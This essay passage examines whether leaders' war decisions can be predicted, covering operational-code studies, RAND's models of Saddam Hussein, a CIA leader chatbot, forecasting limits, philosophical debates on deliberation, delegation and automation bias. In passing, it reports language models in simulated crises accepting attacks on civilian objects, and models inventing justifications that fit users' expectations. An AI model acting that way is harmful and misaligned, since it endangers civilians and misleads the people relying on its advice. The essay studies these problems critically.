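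The researchers used them to predict that Bush's government would be less cooperative and less flexible than Clinton's. They tested this on 159 American moves in four conflicts, taking the moves from newspaper reports and scoring them on the same scale. A move was everything the United States said and did before the opponent acted again.

| Conflict | Average US move after a cooperative move | Average US move after a hostile move |
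|---|---|---|
| Panama (Bush) | −5.00 | −3.56 |
| Iraq (Bush) | −3.89 | −4.24 |
| Haiti (Clinton) | +0.40 | −10.07 |
| Bosnian Serbs (Clinton) | −3.11 | −4.21 |

The expectation about cooperation failed, at least on this measure, since the averages in the table come to about −4.2 for each president. The expectation about flexibility had more support, because Clinton responded to what the opponent had just done, while Bush hardly did. But nearly all of that difference comes from Haiti. Clinton's responses to the Bosnian Serbs did not differ significantly between their friendly and hostile moves.

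Each president also faced different opponents, so the study can't separate the effect of Clinton's character from that of whatever was peculiar about Haiti. Walker and colleagues pointed out in reply that the four opponents were about equally hostile on average. That helps, but most of the result still depends on one opponent, the Haitian junta. The study also wasn't a forecast, because the researchers explained Bush's conduct in Panama using a sample that included speeches he gave in 1990 and 1991, after American troops had removed Panama's ruler.

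An earlier study, *The Interface Between Beliefs and Behavior*, compared Henry Kissinger's academic writings with his conduct of the Vietnam negotiations and found that they matched. This is a better test in one way, because Kissinger had done most of that writing before he took office, but anyone judging the match already knew how he had negotiated. Schafer and Walker (2006), in *Democratic leaders and the democratic peace*, also explained a conflict that was already over. They studied Clinton and Tony Blair during the Kosovo conflict and concluded that leaders' individual beliefs matter when democracies confront non-democracies.

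None of these scores measures how much a leader values an outcome. A low score for friendliness suggests that he expects hostility, much as a ship's captain might estimate the chance of an attack before looking at the radar. The score could help an analyst separate the leader's beliefs from his values, but she couldn't use it to work out how many of his own soldiers he would accept losing to take a province.

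### Personality in interview answers

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis, which scores leaders on seven traits, including belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence and distrust of others. It uses leaders' answers to interviewers, since speechwriters have less control over them than over speeches. Most of the scores are proportions. For conceptual complexity, a coder counts words such as "possibility" and "trend", then divides by the total number of these and words such as "certainly" and "irreversible". A leader who uses 30 of the first kind and 20 of the second scores 0.6.

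Analysts compare a leader's scores with averages for other leaders and use the results to classify his leadership style. They expect a leader with a strong need for power and a strong belief that he can control events to challenge limits on what he can do. They expect one who scores higher on self-confidence than on complexity to ignore unwelcome information. Hermann found that Saddam Hussein scored high on nationalism, need for power, distrust and self-confidence, and classed him as "expansionistic".

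That seems right, but she published it in 2003, long after he had invaded Iran and Kuwait. Hermann also reported that 21 of her profiles closely matched what journalists and former officials had said about the leaders, which is some evidence that the word counts measure something real. Still, an analyst who could ask those journalists would gain little from the counting, and a good description of a man's character may not be enough to predict what he will do next month. Hermann's early work on 45 heads of government found that personality influenced foreign policy most when the leader had little interest or training in it, so even an accurate profile should be less useful for an experienced ruler.

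The scores also depend on whether people or software do the coding. Hermann's human coders gave 87 heads of state an average of 0.41 for distrust, while software gave 51 political leaders an average of 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A leader who scores 0.30 is below average by the first standard and far above average by the second. The two groups contained different leaders, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An agency that switched from human coders to software but kept using the old average could mistake a highly distrustful leader for a trusting one.

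### Two models of Saddam Hussein

RAND researchers tried to reconstruct how an adversary would reason about his options. In the 1980s they built a war-gaming system with over a million lines of code. Programs played the Soviet Union and the United States, and decided whether to go to war, escalate or stop. Kulick and Davis report in *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases* that almost nobody outside RAND used the whole system because it was too complicated, and that most users preferred human teams to the programs. Davis and his colleague John Arquilla then turned to models simple enough to explain in a meeting.

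In 1990 Davis and his colleagues drew up two versions of Saddam Hussein. Both were ruthless, ambitious and short of money. One was pragmatic and cautious, and mainly wanted higher oil prices and relief from Iraq's debts. The other wanted to be a great man of history, had contempt for American staying power and was more willing to take risks. American intelligence agencies favoured the cautious version until Saddam invaded Kuwait. Davis thinks officials had assumed that Saddam was as prudent as they were.

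A model like this grades the likely, best and worst outcomes of each option. RAND used words such as "good" and "very bad", and in the Saddam work the researchers turned their grades for risk into numbers and weighted them to suit the character. Suppose invading Kuwait scores 4 for its likely outcome, 10 for its best and −10 for its worst, while staying out scores −1 because the debts remain.

| | Weight on likely, best and worst outcomes | Value of invading | Choice |
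|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious Saddam | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | −2.4 | Stay out |
| Risk-taking Saddam | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | +5.0 | Invade |

The two Saddams in this invented example agree about everything that might happen, but they make opposite choices because they weigh disaster and glory differently. An analyst with excellent information about tanks and oil prices could therefore still predict the wrong choice.

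In July 1990 Davis and his colleagues had officials from several American agencies play a game about a threat to Kuwait. The participants spent two hours repeating that Saddam would only bluff, and then the organisers made them work through what they would do if he wasn't bluffing. Saddam invaded a few weeks later. One participant, a senior intelligence officer, was perhaps the first in the real crisis to conclude that an invasion was coming, and Davis credits the game with influencing him.

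This is the most favourable example on record for leader models, and it comes from the people who built them. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if analysts draw up a cautious and a reckless version of every dictator, one of the two will usually look right afterwards. To know how much to trust the reckless version, we would need to know how often it predicted an invasion that never came. Kulick and Davis report that the methods were later applied to North Korea, and that officials found the analysis interesting but not persuasive enough. They also describe a British group's use of similar methods on Slobodan Milosevic, which officials reportedly found useful. Neither account gives much information about accuracy.

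Davis would probably reply that he wanted governments to keep both models of Saddam in mind, rather than pick the right one, and to make plans that would work tolerably against either. He warns that choosing one model loses this advantage. His approach is sensible, and it requires much less of a leader model than predicting a choice does.

### Chatbots that play a president

A language model can play a leader when given a description of him and asked to answer in character. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, describes a tool that lets CIA analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency built it over two years to help analysts with the profiles they already wrote from secret and public information. The CIA's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put the tool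 to use. The article mentions no test of whether the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would, though the CIA may have run one in secret.

A leader's virtual double can hold a convincing conversation without accurately predicting the leader's choices. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn that language models invent justifications for their recommendations, and that these tend to fit what the user expects. Such explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. For example, an analyst who already thinks a president is bluffing might ask the president's virtual double, receive three plausible reasons for bluffing, and treat them as new evidence.

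Past crises make poor tests too. A chatbot playing Saddam Hussein on 1 August 1990 may well predict the invasion of Kuwait because its training data contain many accounts of it. In a fair test, analysts would record the chatbot's predictions about dozens of decisions before a leader made them. They would then compare its score with that of people who hadn't used it, and with a simple guess that the leader will carry on as before. That guess would be hard to beat, because most leaders do carry on as before in most weeks.

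### Language models in simulated crises

War games at least show how language models behave when they have to choose. Drinkall counted civilian targets in 90 simulated crises across three regions and measured how much civilian harm GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 accepted over several turns.

The models broke the legal rule against attacking civilian objects at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Their tolerance for harm also rose during a crisis, from an average score of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The score is a simulated version of the figure that military planners use for civilian casualties. This rise is worrying in an adviser, though the crises may have become more serious, and a human staff might also have accepted more harm by then.

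Over the whole game, LLaMA's average harm score was 28.4 and Gemini's was 17.6. If the choice of model changes how much harm a simulated country accepts, a virtual president's answer may depend as much on which company trained the model as on the president being simulated. Analysts could reduce the problem by putting the same question to several models and treating disagreement as a warning, much as Davis wanted officials to keep two versions of Saddam in mind. Agreement would offer only limited reassurance, because the models may have learned from much of the same text.

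Drinkall does not claim to measure the models against correct answers, since a conflict rarely has a single right answer. Newer models may choose quite differently from these three, but they will still face no consequences for their choices. A language model that orders a strike on a port can't lose a brother there or face a coup the next morning, as a real leader could. Human players in a war game are also safe from the consequences, but they can at least imagine them from experience.

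### Checking a forecast of war

A sufficiently vague forecast can't be wrong. In Herodotus, an oracle tells Croesus, the king of Lydia, that if he attacks the Persians he will destroy a great empire, which turns out to be his own. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells the story for commanders considering AI to support their decisions. A forecast can be checked only if it has a clearly defined event, a date and a probability, like the ones Lanir and Kahneman gave Israel's foreign ministry in 1975.

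Even then, the share of forecasts that are correct can be a poor measure of their usefulness. Suppose a government watches 1,000 pairs of rival countries for a year and 10 of the pairs go to war. Someone who predicts peace every time is right in 99% of cases but never warns of a war. A program that predicts 8 of the 10 wars and gives a false alarm for 5% of the peaceful pairs is right in only 95% of cases but is far more useful. Still, only 8 of its roughly 58 alarms, or 14%, are real. By the same reasoning as the captain's rule for firing, a government should mobilise on such an alarm only if an unprepared war would be more than about six times as bad as a needless mobilisation.

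Military planners have long had physical models, for instance of how a bomb scatters fragments, and "campaign models" that estimate how a whole war would go. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Commanders use the unvalidated models anyway, to organise a decision or challenge their own assumptions. Companies and officials now propose AI that would forecast crises, popular uprisings and the chance that a battle plan will succeed.

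People may not do better than a program. National security officials tend to be badly overconfident in their probability estimates, so even a mediocre program might improve on them. It would be sensible to compare the program alone, the officials alone, and the officials using the program on the same questions.

### Too few wars to learn from

A company that forecasts shopping has millions of purchases to learn from. According to Probasco and colleagues, someone who wants to forecast uprisings may have huge quantities of social media posts and news reports but, at most, a few hundred uprisings. A model of one leader has much less data. For example, Saddam Hussein had invaded only one neighbour, Iran, before he invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

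Old cases may also stop being relevant. Models that had forecast shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A leader's habits can change just as abruptly when he falls ill, loses an ally or sees his enemy acquire a new weapon.

Better models could ease part of this problem. Probasco and colleagues thought in 2025 that where data are scarce, AI is less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis, which draws on a richer understanding of the context. That is a strong objection to a program trained only on a table of past uprisings, but a weaker one to a language model that was trained on histories of the country and can take a new prime minister or a bad harvest into account.

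But there are few wars to test any model against. Suppose a model gives each of 20 separate crises a 10% chance of war, and three wars follow. The chance of exactly three wars is 19% if the model is right and 21% if the true probability was 20% in every crisis. So even after 20 crises, which might take decades, nobody could tell from the result whether the model had understated the danger by half. That ten-point difference is as large as the increase that the Israeli director-general called small.

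Simulation can supply extra cases when researchers understand a system and can test their simulation of it, as they can with missiles and tanks. It is much less helpful for predicting a leader's decision to start a war. A thousand simulated crises would mostly repeat the assumptions about leaders already built into the program or language model.

### Secrets and lies

Sensors can't record intentions, so analysts have to infer what a leader thinks from his words and actions, and he may be trying to deceive them. He can move tanks at night, broadcast false orders or give a peaceful speech on the eve of an attack. Some leaders are better than others at avoiding surveillance, so a model may have less information about them. Armies also misjudge their own side, for example when a unit's radio breaks and it can't report its position.

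Better models could do a lot to help detect deception. Software can compare a speech with fuel deliveries, hospital orders and satellite photographs, and flag inconsistencies in far more places than a staff could watch. This makes deception harder, since an army has to fake several kinds of evidence at once. But an enemy who knows which evidence the software checks will fake that first. And if a ruler has told nobody what he plans to do, there may be nothing to find until he gives the order.

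More information also doesn't help if analysts discount it. RAND built its model of a risk-taking Saddam partly because he had made bitter, bombastic speeches. Anyone could read them, but it was hard to know whether he meant them. A program that treated every threat as sincere would have been right about Saddam in 1990 but wrong about many other dictators.

### Opponents who respond to the forecast

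What an enemy will do often depends on what we do. *Enemy Course of Action Prediction* (Rector, 1995), a US Army monograph based on interviews with 32 planners, describes the "Catch-22" this creates. Operations planners want to know the enemy's plan before they make their own, but intelligence planners need to know their own side's plan before they can predict the enemy's. The two groups went back and forth until one enemy plan fitted one friendly plan, which used up most of their planning time and left them with only one plan worked out in full. Rector thought that staffs in a hurry should plan against what the enemy can do rather than try to guess what he intends.

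Better models could make this circularity much less of a problem. Software could quickly produce a separate forecast for each plan, for example that the enemy will probably retreat if we cross the river and counterattack if we wait.

Prediction is harder when the enemy anticipates it. Suppose an attacker can take a coast road or a mountain road, and the defender can guard only one. Getting through unopposed is worth 3 on the coast road and 1 on the mountain road, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Because the coast road is worth more, the defender will tend to guard it, which makes it a bad choice for the attacker. The attacker's safest policy is to choose at random, taking the mountain road three times out of four. The defender should guard the coast road three times out of four, and then the attacker gains 0.75 on average by either route.

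Even a perfect model of this attacker's values could only predict a 75% probability that he will take the mountain road. If the defender therefore always guarded that road, an attacker who found out would take the coast road and gain 3. Being predictable puts the attacker at a disadvantage, so unlike a hurricane, he has a reason to be unpredictable.

Commanders sometimes misjudge what an enemy will do, and the enemy benefits. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf understood that Iraq's generals did not believe his forces would seriously consider attacking through the western desert. Davis gives this as an example of one side having a correct model of the other side's incorrect model. Better prediction software would help whichever side had it first, but the advantage may largely disappear once both sides have it. In an essay for Brookings (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay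 expect a clever enemy to change the problem if AI becomes good at solving it.

Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If a country reinforces its border because a model forecast an invasion, and no invasion follows, the warning may have prevented a war or it may have been a false alarm. The model's makers will tend to favour the first explanation, but nobody can be sure which is right.

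### What no amount of data would remove

Probasco and colleagues contrast predicting a ballistic missile's path with predicting human choices. After the missile's engine stops, its path depends mostly on its speed and direction, which radar can measure, and on gravity and the air, whose effects physicists understand. A computer can therefore work out roughly where the missile will land. But nobody has equations for a president's decision whether to launch it, or can measure most of what goes into that decision. Even the weather, which follows physical laws and has long been measured, can be predicted reliably only about a week ahead.

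They add that some uncertainty is irreducible. Someone who flips a fair coin thousands of times can become almost certain that it lands heads half the time, but will know no more about the next flip than before. They compare the question "What will my enemy do next?" to guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors.

People are bad at choosing randomly, so a program trained on an hour of someone's rock, paper, scissors games may well beat that person. Much of the uncertainty about a leader could likewise come from patterns that nobody has noticed yet, such as always waiting for a certain general's approval. Better models have a good chance of finding regularities that analysts have missed, so it would be rash to declare any particular level of accuracy impossible.

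Some uncertainty would remain even so. A president may not have made up his mind yet, and his eventual decision may depend on an event that hasn't happened, such as a nervous sailor shooting down an airliner. In that case, neither the president nor a perfect copy of his character could tell us what he will do. A good model would give only a probability.

Probasco and colleagues conclude that people must still exercise judgement because uncertainty remains, but that doesn't quite follow. The captain's rule for firing works with any probability, so a machine could apply it under uncertainty once someone had weighed the two mistakes against each other. And someone would have to weigh the losses even if the enemy's next move were certain, like the commander who knows that a mission will kill its pilot.

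## Whether a correct prediction of a leader's choice could replace the choice

Suppose a president is on a plane that has lost its communications, and her staff have twenty minutes to decide whether to bomb an army massing on an ally's border. They have a model trained on every decision she has made in office. It has predicted her decisions with 95% accuracy, which is far higher than anyone has demonstrated for a real model of a leader. It now predicts that she would order the strike. The staff could treat this as a good guess about what she would decide, or they could treat it as her decision and carry it out.

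Predictions that are 95% accurate on average could still often be wrong about rare decisions like this one, just as someone who predicts peace every year is nearly always right but misses every war. Even if the figure holds for this decision, several philosophers give reasons to think that having a prediction of her choice is not the same as having her choice.

### Making up one's mind

A president who wonders whether she will order a strike normally thinks about the ally's safety, the villages nearby and other aspects of the strike, rather than looking through the record of her past orders. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, the philosopher Richard Moran asks why people should know their own minds differently from how they know other people's. He answers that a person can settle what she will do by weighing the reasons for doing it, whereas an observer can only collect evidence about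 her.

Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit. When the gambler comes near the tables again, he looks to his resolution to stop him as a wall would, but finds that it will stop him only if he still accepts his reasons for quitting. His friends can reasonably predict from the resolution that he will stay away. He can't rely on their prediction in the same way, because its accuracy depends on whether he stays committed.

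If the president could be reached and saw a forecast that she was 95% likely to order the strike, she would be in the gambler's position. The model learned from decisions that she made by weighing reasons. If she decided by following the forecast instead, she would no longer be weighing reasons, which is what made the model accurate.

The president could still learn from the forecast. She might notice that she nearly always sends bombers after an ally telephones her, and be more careful this time. Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between observing oneself and deliberating takes place within deliberation, and this use of a forecast fits that description well. Critics have also asked what is supposed to be wrong with viewing oneself as a spectator would, and Moran takes up the question in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*. Nothing seems wrong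 with it as long as the president goes on to decide.

The staff, however, are more like the gambler's friends. They can predict what she would do and rely on the prediction without contradicting Moran's argument. But she has never considered this strike, so they have no decision of hers to obey. If they bomb the army, they have made the decision themselves, and "she would have done the same" is their reason for it.

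### Odds on one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi went further and argued that someone deliberating should not assign probabilities to her own options. Spohn's main reason was that such probabilities don't help her decide. A president choosing between bombing and negotiating should pick whichever she thinks better, and how likely she is to pick it makes no difference to which is better.

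Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about bets. Suppose the president prefers negotiating, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she negotiates. She can guarantee a win by negotiating, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $100. If a person's betting odds show her degree of belief, she must be certain that she will negotiate. But then she no longer regards bombing as a serious possibility, and the rules of rational choice have no options left to eliminate. Levi concludes that she should not assign a probability to her own choice while she is deciding. He claims only that such a probability would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation, not that she couldn't have one.

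In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz objects that the leader might be wary of the bet if she doubted she would go through with negotiating. Levi replies that negotiating is then not fully under her control, so she isn't facing the kind of choice he had in mind.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects inferring people's beliefs from their bets. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure, and a bet on one's own choice does the same. He also points out that the president can be certain she won't bomb and still be able to. Even if she were certain she would choose rationally, she might still need time to work out which choice was rational.

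Hájek thinks people usually have good evidence about what they will choose, including their past choices and slight inclinations that nobody else can detect. If someone is torn between two job offers and one university raises its offer by $10,000, she will think herself more likely to accept it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a person repeatedly revising the probability that she will choose each option, until one probability is close to 1.

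A 95% accurate model makes Hájek's case stronger. He observes that people should normally adopt the probabilities of a source they regard as expert, such as a weather forecaster. If the president knows the model's record, it would be odd to forbid her to believe its forecast just because she has started thinking about the strike. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, suspect that much of this dispute is about terminology or which model of decision each side has in mind.

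The dispute concerns only what the president may believe about her own choice. Spohn and Levi don't deny that her staff can give odds on it. But Spohn's first point still holds for the strike, despite Hájek's criticism. A 95% chance that she will bomb is not a reason for her or anyone else to bomb, unless there is some further reason to do what she would do.

The philosopher Amanda Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers a different limit. A free agent's choice may sometimes be impossible to predict, even with full information about her and her circumstances, and even if it isn't random. In a simple case, a president reads every forecast about herself and does the opposite. No forecast she sees can be right, although one kept from her in a sealed envelope could be. A president on a silent plane sees no forecast, so her staff wouldn't have this problem.

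### When neither option is better

Some choices are hard even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. Suppose kidnappers are holding twelve hostages, and the president can send soldiers to free them or negotiate for their release. The raid would be quicker and would deter other kidnappers, while negotiating would put fewer lives at immediate risk. After long thought she judges that neither option is better.

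That might mean they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a test for this in *Hard Choices*. Suppose planners find a better landing site, which makes the raid slightly safer. If the raid and the negotiations had been equally good, this improvement would make the raid the better choice. If the president still judges that neither is better, they weren't equal before. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equal.

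This creates a difficulty for any model that gives each option a single payoff. Let u be the payoff. If neither of two options is better, their payoffs must be equal, so

u(raid) = u(negotiation), and u(improved raid) = u(negotiation).

So u(improved raid) = u(raid), although everyone agrees that the improved raid is better. No set of payoffs can represent all three judgements. A model could still predict that she will choose the raid 60% of the time, but it couldn't derive that prediction from payoffs that accurately represented her judgements.

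An obvious objection to Chang's argument is that one option really is better and the president can't tell which. Chang has two replies, but both are weaker for a hostage raid than for a choice between desserts. The first is that a person who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to her, so if she finds neither better, she isn't missing any information. A president has no such authority over whether a raid is worth the risk to the hostages. The second is that people can be sure enough for practical purposes that neither option is better, but Chang accepts that being sure becomes harder as the stakes rise.

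In Chang's view, someone who faces options on a par can commit to one of them. The president might commit to the principle of never bargaining with kidnappers, which would give her a reason for the raid that she didn't have before. Or she might drift, perhaps by taking the option her party will complain about least. Chang thinks drifting can be rational too, but that people shape who they are by committing. In an interview reported in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she holds that machines, however sophisticated, can't make such commitments for us.

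If that is right, a model could predict that the president would commit to the raid, but the reason that would settle the choice wouldn't exist until she did. With only the forecast, her staff would lack that reason and could only make a commitment of their own.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes machines' help with such decisions, even whether to go to war, and expects machines that choose for people to become more common regardless of what governments do. She wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices, so that people enter the process at the right point. A machine that displayed "these are on a par" would be more useful to the president's staff than one that displayed "raid, 60%".

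Chang's account fits career choices better than decisions about hostage raids, though. Someone who commits to being a philosopher instead of a lawyer creates a reason that mainly concerns her own life. The soldiers and hostages who might die in a raid have made no such commitment, and their families could ask why the president's act of will should count for more than a coin toss. The best answer is probably that the president's office entitles her to decide and obliges her to explain, which is a political reason that doesn't depend on Chang's theory.

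### Preferences that form during the choice

Predicting a choice also assumes there is something definite to predict. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. One bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss if the bet failed. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Their answers depended on how the researchers asked, so it is difficult to say which bet they preferred.

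People also tend to value things more after choosing them. Jack Brehm reported this in 1956, after letting women choose between household appliances they had already rated. Part of the effect could be an illusion, since a choice may only reveal a preference that the first rating measured badly. Tali Sharot and colleagues addressed this in 2010 by having people choose between holiday destinations they never saw on the screen, so that their choices couldn't reflect what they already liked. The participants still rated the destinations higher once they believed they had chosen them.

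These choices had little at stake, and a president who has thought about war for thirty years may have much firmer preferences than a student thinking about a $4 bet. The results also don't make people unpredictable, since psychologists can predict the reversal between choosing and pricing quite well. But the model might correctly predict that the president would order the strike if an adviser asked, "Do we defend our ally?" and refuse if he asked, "Do we start a war tonight?" If her staff relied on the prediction, the person who worded the question for the model would determine whether the strike went ahead.

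### Kennedy's thirteen days

President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings with advisers about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, so historians can follow his stated priorities almost day by day. At the first meeting, on 16 October 1962, he said, "We're going to take out these missiles," and the main open question was how much else to bomb. Late on 18 October he noted in a dictation that opinion had moved from an air strike to a blockade. He announced the blockade publicly on 22 October.

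Kennedy's view of a bargain changed even more. On the first day he remarked how dangerous it would be if the United States put such missiles in Turkey, and an adviser pointed out that it already had. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly offered to exchange the missiles in Cuba for the ones in Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers disliked the idea, but he told them that to any rational man it would look like "a very fair trade". That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador privately that the missiles would leave Turkey within months. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

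A model fitted to what Kennedy said on 16 October would probably have predicted an air strike, and acting on that prediction might have started a nuclear war. He wanted the missiles out and wanted to avoid a nuclear war throughout, so his change of course doesn't show that his deepest values changed. Some of it came from better forecasts, such as his air force's admission that it could not promise to destroy every missile. As with the two captains who had identical records but different values, we can't fully separate what Kennedy believed from what he cared about using the tapes. But they do show him changing his mind, partly by arguing about it, about how much he would give up to avoid a war. A better model might have predicted that he would talk tough at first and then look for a way out, but it would have had to predict the effect of the argument as well as his character.

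During the crisis, on 23 October, Kennedy approved a response in case an American U-2 spy plane was shot down over Cuba. He expected to attack the anti-aircraft site responsible, and he authorised his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to order the attack if the evidence was clear and Kennedy was unavailable. Four days later a missile brought down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy was available, and he held off on the attack he had expected to order.

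If Kennedy had been on a plane without a radio, McNamara could have used Kennedy's authority to order an attack that Kennedy would have refused to order. So the episode counts against standing orders as well as predictions. Both rely on what a leader thought earlier, and on 23 October Kennedy was wrong about what he would decide on 27 October.

### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. They usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review led by David Shalowitz found that relatives correctly predicted patients' preferences in hypothetical cases only about 68% of the time. Bioethicists, among them Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014, have therefore debated models that would predict what such a patient would want. A simple model might use the preferences of people of the same age and background.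 In later proposals, a language model would learn from the patient's own messages and other writing.

The comparison supports the president's staff in one respect. Somebody has to act, and doing nothing is also a choice that the absent person might have rejected. The president's deputies will guess what she would want anyway, and if their guesses are right 70% of the time, it seems perverse to ignore a model that is right 95% of the time. Moran's argument doesn't count against relying on a prediction in the hospital either. The patient decides nothing while unconscious, but it still seems right to respect what she would have chosen.

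A patient's predicted choice about treatment deserves respect because the treatment happens to her. She has a special claim to decide what is done to her own body, and she will live or die with the result. If the model predicts incorrectly, she is also the main person wronged. A president's strike would fall mostly on people across a border and on her own country's soldiers. None of them has any reason to care that bombing suits the president's personality. Her preferences count because of her office, so they count for much less when she can't perform its duties.

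Hospitals and governments also respond differently when a person becomes unable to decide. A hospital asks a relative to set aside his own wishes and say what the patient would have wanted. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president becomes acting president when the president is unable to serve, and the amendment does not require him to decide as she would have. He may refuse a strike she would have ordered because he thinks her policy is foolish. The country replaces an absent leader with another person who can decide, and a perfect prediction of her choice would only let him know what she would have done.

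A better argument for the model is that its choices are good. Perhaps the president decides wisely when rested, and the model was trained on those decisions, while the vice president is frightened and has slept for two hours. That is a serious reason to give the model's output weight. But it would apply equally to a model of some other wise president, so it doesn't support calling the output this president's decision.

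### Delegation and substitution

When a leader delegates, she gives someone else the power to decide within limits she sets, and she can take that power back. Ship captains have such power under rules of engagement, and Kennedy gave it to McNamara. Substitution happens when others treat something as her decision although she never gave it that status. The president's staff would be substituting the model for her if they carried out its forecast of her choice on their own initiative.

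The president could give the model's prediction authority by signing an order before she boarded the plane. The order might say that if the enemy crossed the border while she was out of contact, her commanders should do what the model predicted she would do. If the law let her delegate that power, commanders who bombed the army because the model predicted she would do so would be carrying out her order. The prediction's authority would come from that order, not from the model's accuracy. Moran discusses someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job. The coin settles the matter only because he has agreed to abide by it and hasn't changed his mind. A president could likewise order her commanders to follow a coin toss. The order would be disgraceful, but commanders who obeyed it would be carrying out her decision, which they would not be doing if they followed a 95% accurate model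 she had never authorised.

The model's accuracy affects whether delegating to it is sensible. But even if the model is accurate, an order to follow it differs from most standing orders because it doesn't specify the action. Before a president signs "If they shoot down a U-2, attack the site", she can think about the attack she is approving. If she signs "Do what I would do", she has to trust that the model will apply her values to situations she hasn't imagined. She could narrow the order by listing the targets and setting an expiry date, which would also let her think about more of what she was approving.

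Her power to revoke the order is of limited use, because the order would take effect only when she couldn't be reached. The same was true of Kennedy's plan. But McNamara was a person, and if Kennedy had been out of contact on 27 October, McNamara could have noticed that a settlement was close and held back. An order that lets commanders override the model keeps this safeguard, and the commanders would then have to judge for themselves whether to override it.

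If the staff act without any such order, the president may land, learn what they did and say that she would have done the same. This would confirm the forecast. She could also defend the strike in public and accept the political consequences, as leaders sometimes do for subordinates who exceeded their orders. But she still wouldn't have decided to bomb the army. If she were horrified by the strike, her staff could hardly tell her that it had been her own choice.

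## Whether people who approve machine advice still judge for themselves

An officer who approves a machine's recommendation has formally made a decision, but may not have used their own judgement, which the case for keeping people responsible assumes they did. The officer might accept advice that their own evidence should have led them to doubt, which is called automation bias. Or they might think hard about everything on their screen and miss something that the software had left out.

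Following a machine's advice can be good judgement. Suppose an officer is 55% sure that a lorry belongs to the enemy, and a system that is right 80% of the time classes it as civilian. If the system's mistakes are independent of his, he should lower his estimate to about 23%. If the system were right only half the time, he should ignore its answer. So an experiment can't show whether people judged well just by counting how often they change their answers.

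### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants practised on five aircraft, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, with parts of the picture hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

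Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

That is plausible, but these figures include changes for the better as well as for the worse. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they had correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The evidence about real experts is thin because only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

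*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman et al., 2024) reports experiments in which the machine's advice carried no information about the right answer, so relying on it was a mistake. In the first, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

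When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72% of all trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 54% of their final answers were right. That figure would have been about 46% if they had given way equally often whether they were right or wrong, so they were somewhat more likely to resist when they were right. Those who gave way rated their confidence at about 48 out of 100 both before and after. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Armies may want to rely on such warnings, but participants here still gave way more than half the time.

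The participants didn't know that the robot was guessing, and nobody told them during the task whether they had been right. Anyone who assumed the robot was fairly accurate had the same reason to give way as the officer with the lorry. The experiment therefore shows that people give weight to a machine's opinion before they know how good it is. We can infer less from it about an officer who knows a system's error rate and can look for more evidence, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it as a model of military targeting.

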